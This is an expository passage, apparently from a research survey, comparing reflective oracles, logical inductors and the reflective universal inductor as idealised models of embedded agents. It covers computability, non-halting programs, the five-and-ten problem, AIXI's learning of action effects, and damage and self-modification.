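These results apply to oracles too. Suppose an approximate oracle has to be right only when a machine's probability differs from the threshold by more than ε. The comparison machine outputs 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2, so an agent that chooses with one query loses at most 2ε in expected utility, and several such agents play a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. A fast method for finding the approximate oracle's answers would therefore also solve Rubinstein's games quickly.

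Defenders can reply that this difficulty comes from Nash equilibrium and not from the oracle, since any method for finding what equilibrium players do in every game would face it. The correlated version of reflective oracles avoids some of the difficulty because its solutions correspond to correlated equilibria, and linear programming can find one quickly if the game's payoffs are written out in full.

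### The reflective universal inductor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, keeps an oracle but restricts its questions to one predictor, the reflective universal inductor. The construction starts with machines that write a string of bits and may query the oracle. Each machine M gets a weight w(M), such as 2^(−K). If λ_M(h) is the probability that M's output begins with the string h, the predictor is the mixture

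ρ(h) = Σ w(M) · λ_M(h),

and its forecast for the next bit b is ρ(b | h) = ρ(hb)/ρ(h). A query consists of a bit b, a threshold p and a string h. The fixed-point condition is:

- If ρ(b | h) > p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If ρ(b | h) < p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

The oracle may randomize its answer when the two values it compares are equal. The machines in the mixture use this same oracle, so its answers about the mixture's forecasts also affect those forecasts. The paper proves that a solution exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below, but leaves open whether that solution is unique.

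The main difference from a reflective oracle is in how the two treat programs that never halt. Suppose there are three hypotheses. One always outputs 1 and has weight 1/2, one tosses a fair coin for each bit and has weight 1/4, and one loops forever and also has weight 1/4. After a first bit of 1, the inductor's forecast for another 1 is

(1/2 + 1/16)/(1/2 + 1/8) = 0.9.

The looping program adds nothing. But a reflective oracle could complete the looping program so that it outputs a 1 and then a 0. The forecast from the same mixture would then be

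(1/2 + 1/16)/(1/2 + 1/8 + 1/4) ≈ 0.64.

A program that never outputs anything has lowered the forecast. According to the paper, this isn't a serious flaw for prediction, because dominance still limits the total loss. If the true source always outputs 1, its weight of 1/2 limits the extra loss to one bit in both cases.

The inductor leaves out looping programs, but it has to limit queries. Before writing each bit, a machine must calculate, without consulting the oracle, the maximum number of queries it may make. The existence proof needs this rule. For example, without it, a machine could repeat one query until the answer is 1, and then output 1. If the oracle answers 1 with any positive probability, the machine is certain to output 1. If that probability is zero, the machine never outputs anything. This jump in output probability is harmless for a reflective oracle, which may assign a crossover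 value of 1 to a machine that never halts. The inductor has to use the machine's actual output probability, so the jump would break the closed-graph condition of Fan's theorem.

Agents also lose the ability to ask the oracle which of two actions is better, because this oracle answers only questions about ρ. They instead estimate each action's value from ρ's forecasts, and computing a value exactly could take infinitely many queries. The paper's agents therefore plan a limited number of steps ahead and accept a small error, looking further ahead and reducing the error over time. All agents that use the inductor must also have the same prior, whereas one reflective oracle works for agents with different priors.

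### Why the inductor is not a computable replacement

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls its agents incomputable, and a proof by contradiction shows that no program can compute an inductor's oracle. If a program could, it could also estimate ρ's forecasts by binary search and always output a bit to which ρ assigns probability at most 0.6. The hypotheses of ρ include every ordinary program, so they would include this one, but dominance rules out such a source among them, as it did for Solomonoff's predictor.

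The search for a reflective oracle doesn't carry over directly either. It relies on detecting a wrong table of answers in finite time, by finding a machine that outputs a particular bit too often. The inductor's forecasts are ratios, so an apparent error can vanish when a slow machine later adds to the denominator.

Because of the limit on queries, ρ's forecasts change continuously with the table. A halting oracle can compute the forecasts that any given table would produce, so a search that uses one can detect wrong tables in finite time. Some inductor's oracle is therefore limit computable given a halting oracle. This argument doesn't show whether any is limit computable without one.

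The paper suggests a practical counterpart, a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. Such a network returns a forecast without simulating the agents, so it can't get stuck in a regress. If its forecasts are imperfect, explicit reasoning a few levels deep about who predicts whom can improve them. This reasoning adds computation but no new information, and an ideal inductor wouldn't need it. But any such approximation probably gives no positive weight to the true world, and how much of the theory still holds in that case is an open question.

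### Laws of nature that use the oracle

Agents with an oracle can exist only in a world whose laws let them consult it. The reflective class includes every computable world, but these agents can't exist in any of them. Wyeth acknowledges the danger of building a "theory of nothing", since every agent in a world with bounded computation must be bounded.

*Embedded Agency* calls an agent dualistic if it stands outside its environment and is made of more powerful stuff. Ordinary AIXI is the standard example. Reflective oracles remove this difference in power by giving the environment the same oracle. But an embedded agent is also smaller than its environment, and reflective oracles don't capture this. A person can't store a complete model of the universe that contains her, so her hypotheses don't include the true world and the guarantees from dominance don't apply.

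Kusum's theorem on incomplete models is a partial answer. It shows that a reflective predictor learns a computable rule about some of its data even if no machine with the oracle could produce the rest. But the predictor still needs the oracle, and each hypothesis in its mixture still assigns a probability to every bit.

We could also treat the oracle as the limit of giving bounded agents more and more computing power. Wyeth warns that this limit may depend on how the power grows. In Matching Pennies with bounded steps, for example, if A gets n steps and B gets 2^n, B keeps its advantage however large n becomes. A shared reflective oracle resembles only the case where both get the same number of steps.

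### Where the effects of actions come from

The world program W(a) already specifies the effect of each action a. An agent that is part of the world has to work out these effects from a description in which it takes only one action. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the world's, and searches for proofs about the result of each action. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

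If the agent finds a proof of φ, it takes the $5, which makes the first half of φ true. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if φ is provable, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, φ is therefore provable. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

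An agent that uses conditional probabilities faces a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it must divide by zero to find the expected payoff of taking the $10. Wyeth notes that this can't happen to a Solomonoff predictor with a reflective oracle, because such a predictor gives every finite history positive probability.

Even when an action has positive probability, the agent may take it only in unrepresentative cases. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 0.5 and the right path 0.9, but a damaged agent crashes and gets 0. Because only damaged agents go right, the expected payoff given that the agent goes right is 0. The agent therefore keeps going left and never learns that the right path is better. It could learn this by deliberately taking each path now and then,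 as long as it faces similar choices often enough.

In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant of AIXI that learns the effects of its actions from a single sequence of actions and percepts. According to Wyeth's summary of their results, the agent may never learn to predict its percepts if its actions are sufficiently unfortunate, though it isn't known whether AIXI would choose such actions. This can happen because the agent's own choices are not computable, so its hypotheses don't include them. A reflective oracle lets the hypotheses include these choices, so the usual convergence theorems apply. Even then, the agent gets little evidence about actions it rarely takes.

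### Damage and self-modification

A planning agent can also be wrong about what it will do later. Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

Nate Soares had made a related objection about heat. In his game, a box offers an agent one prize, or ten if the agent can break the box's lock with a long computation, but the box destroys all the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI can't take the heat into account, because it doesn't see itself as running on hardware. Wyeth finds the example unconvincing, since an agent that controls which computations it runs would learn from experience that long ones produce heat. He thinks the real difficulty arises when overheating makes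 the agent take actions it didn't choose.

He represents such interference by a function that may replace the chosen action with another. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn about the interference if its policy, the world and this function are all computable with the oracle. If every action also keeps at least some fixed chance of occurring, the agent's estimates of each action's value converge to the correct values, which account for future interference. However, an agent unsure of its own future behavior may refuse to jump into water it could easily swim across, because it assigns some probability to choosing to sink.

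*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves out cases where the agent or its environment rewrites the agent's policy. It lists as an open problem how an agent could safely change its decision-making or goals while staying true to its earlier goals.

### The case for studying unbounded agents

Wyeth defends the idealisation by separating two kinds of problem. An agent with limited computing power has to decide what to calculate and when to use a notebook or calculator. He no longer believes the theory of AIXI can explain much about this, and he thinks a full account of bounded agents would amount to a design for superintelligence. Other problems seem to have little to do with computing power, such as the risk that the environment corrupts an agent's code, or the question of what an agent can infer about the world from its own actions. He therefore asks how an embedded agent with unlimited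 computing power should act.

This approach is most convincing when a problem persists even with the oracle. For example, a reflective agent with a dogmatic prior never tries the action that would correct its mistake, so faster computers alone won't fix this kind of error. Success with the oracle is weaker evidence about bounded agents. An agent with the oracle can approve a successor with one query, but this doesn't show that a bounded agent could.

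The table compares the three constructions.

| | Reflective oracle | Logical inductor | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Output of any machine that uses the oracle | Truth of logical sentences, including sentences about programs | Next bit of a string |
| Computability | Not computable, but some are limit computable | Each day's prices are computable, but their limits are not | Not computable |
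| Questions about itself | Answers are exactly consistent, and some are random | Prices approach consistent values | Forecasts are exactly consistent, and some answers may be random |
| Programs that never halt | Oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs | Probability of halting converges, and stays above 0 if the axioms leave the question open | Add nothing to the forecast |
| Agents' priors | May differ | No prior over worlds required | Must be the same |
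| Choosing an action | Exact, with one query for two actions | Depends on approximate prices | Approximate, looking a limited number of steps ahead |
| Matching Pennies | Exact equilibrium if the players know the game | Prices approach 1/2, but no exact equilibrium on any day | No exact best responses |
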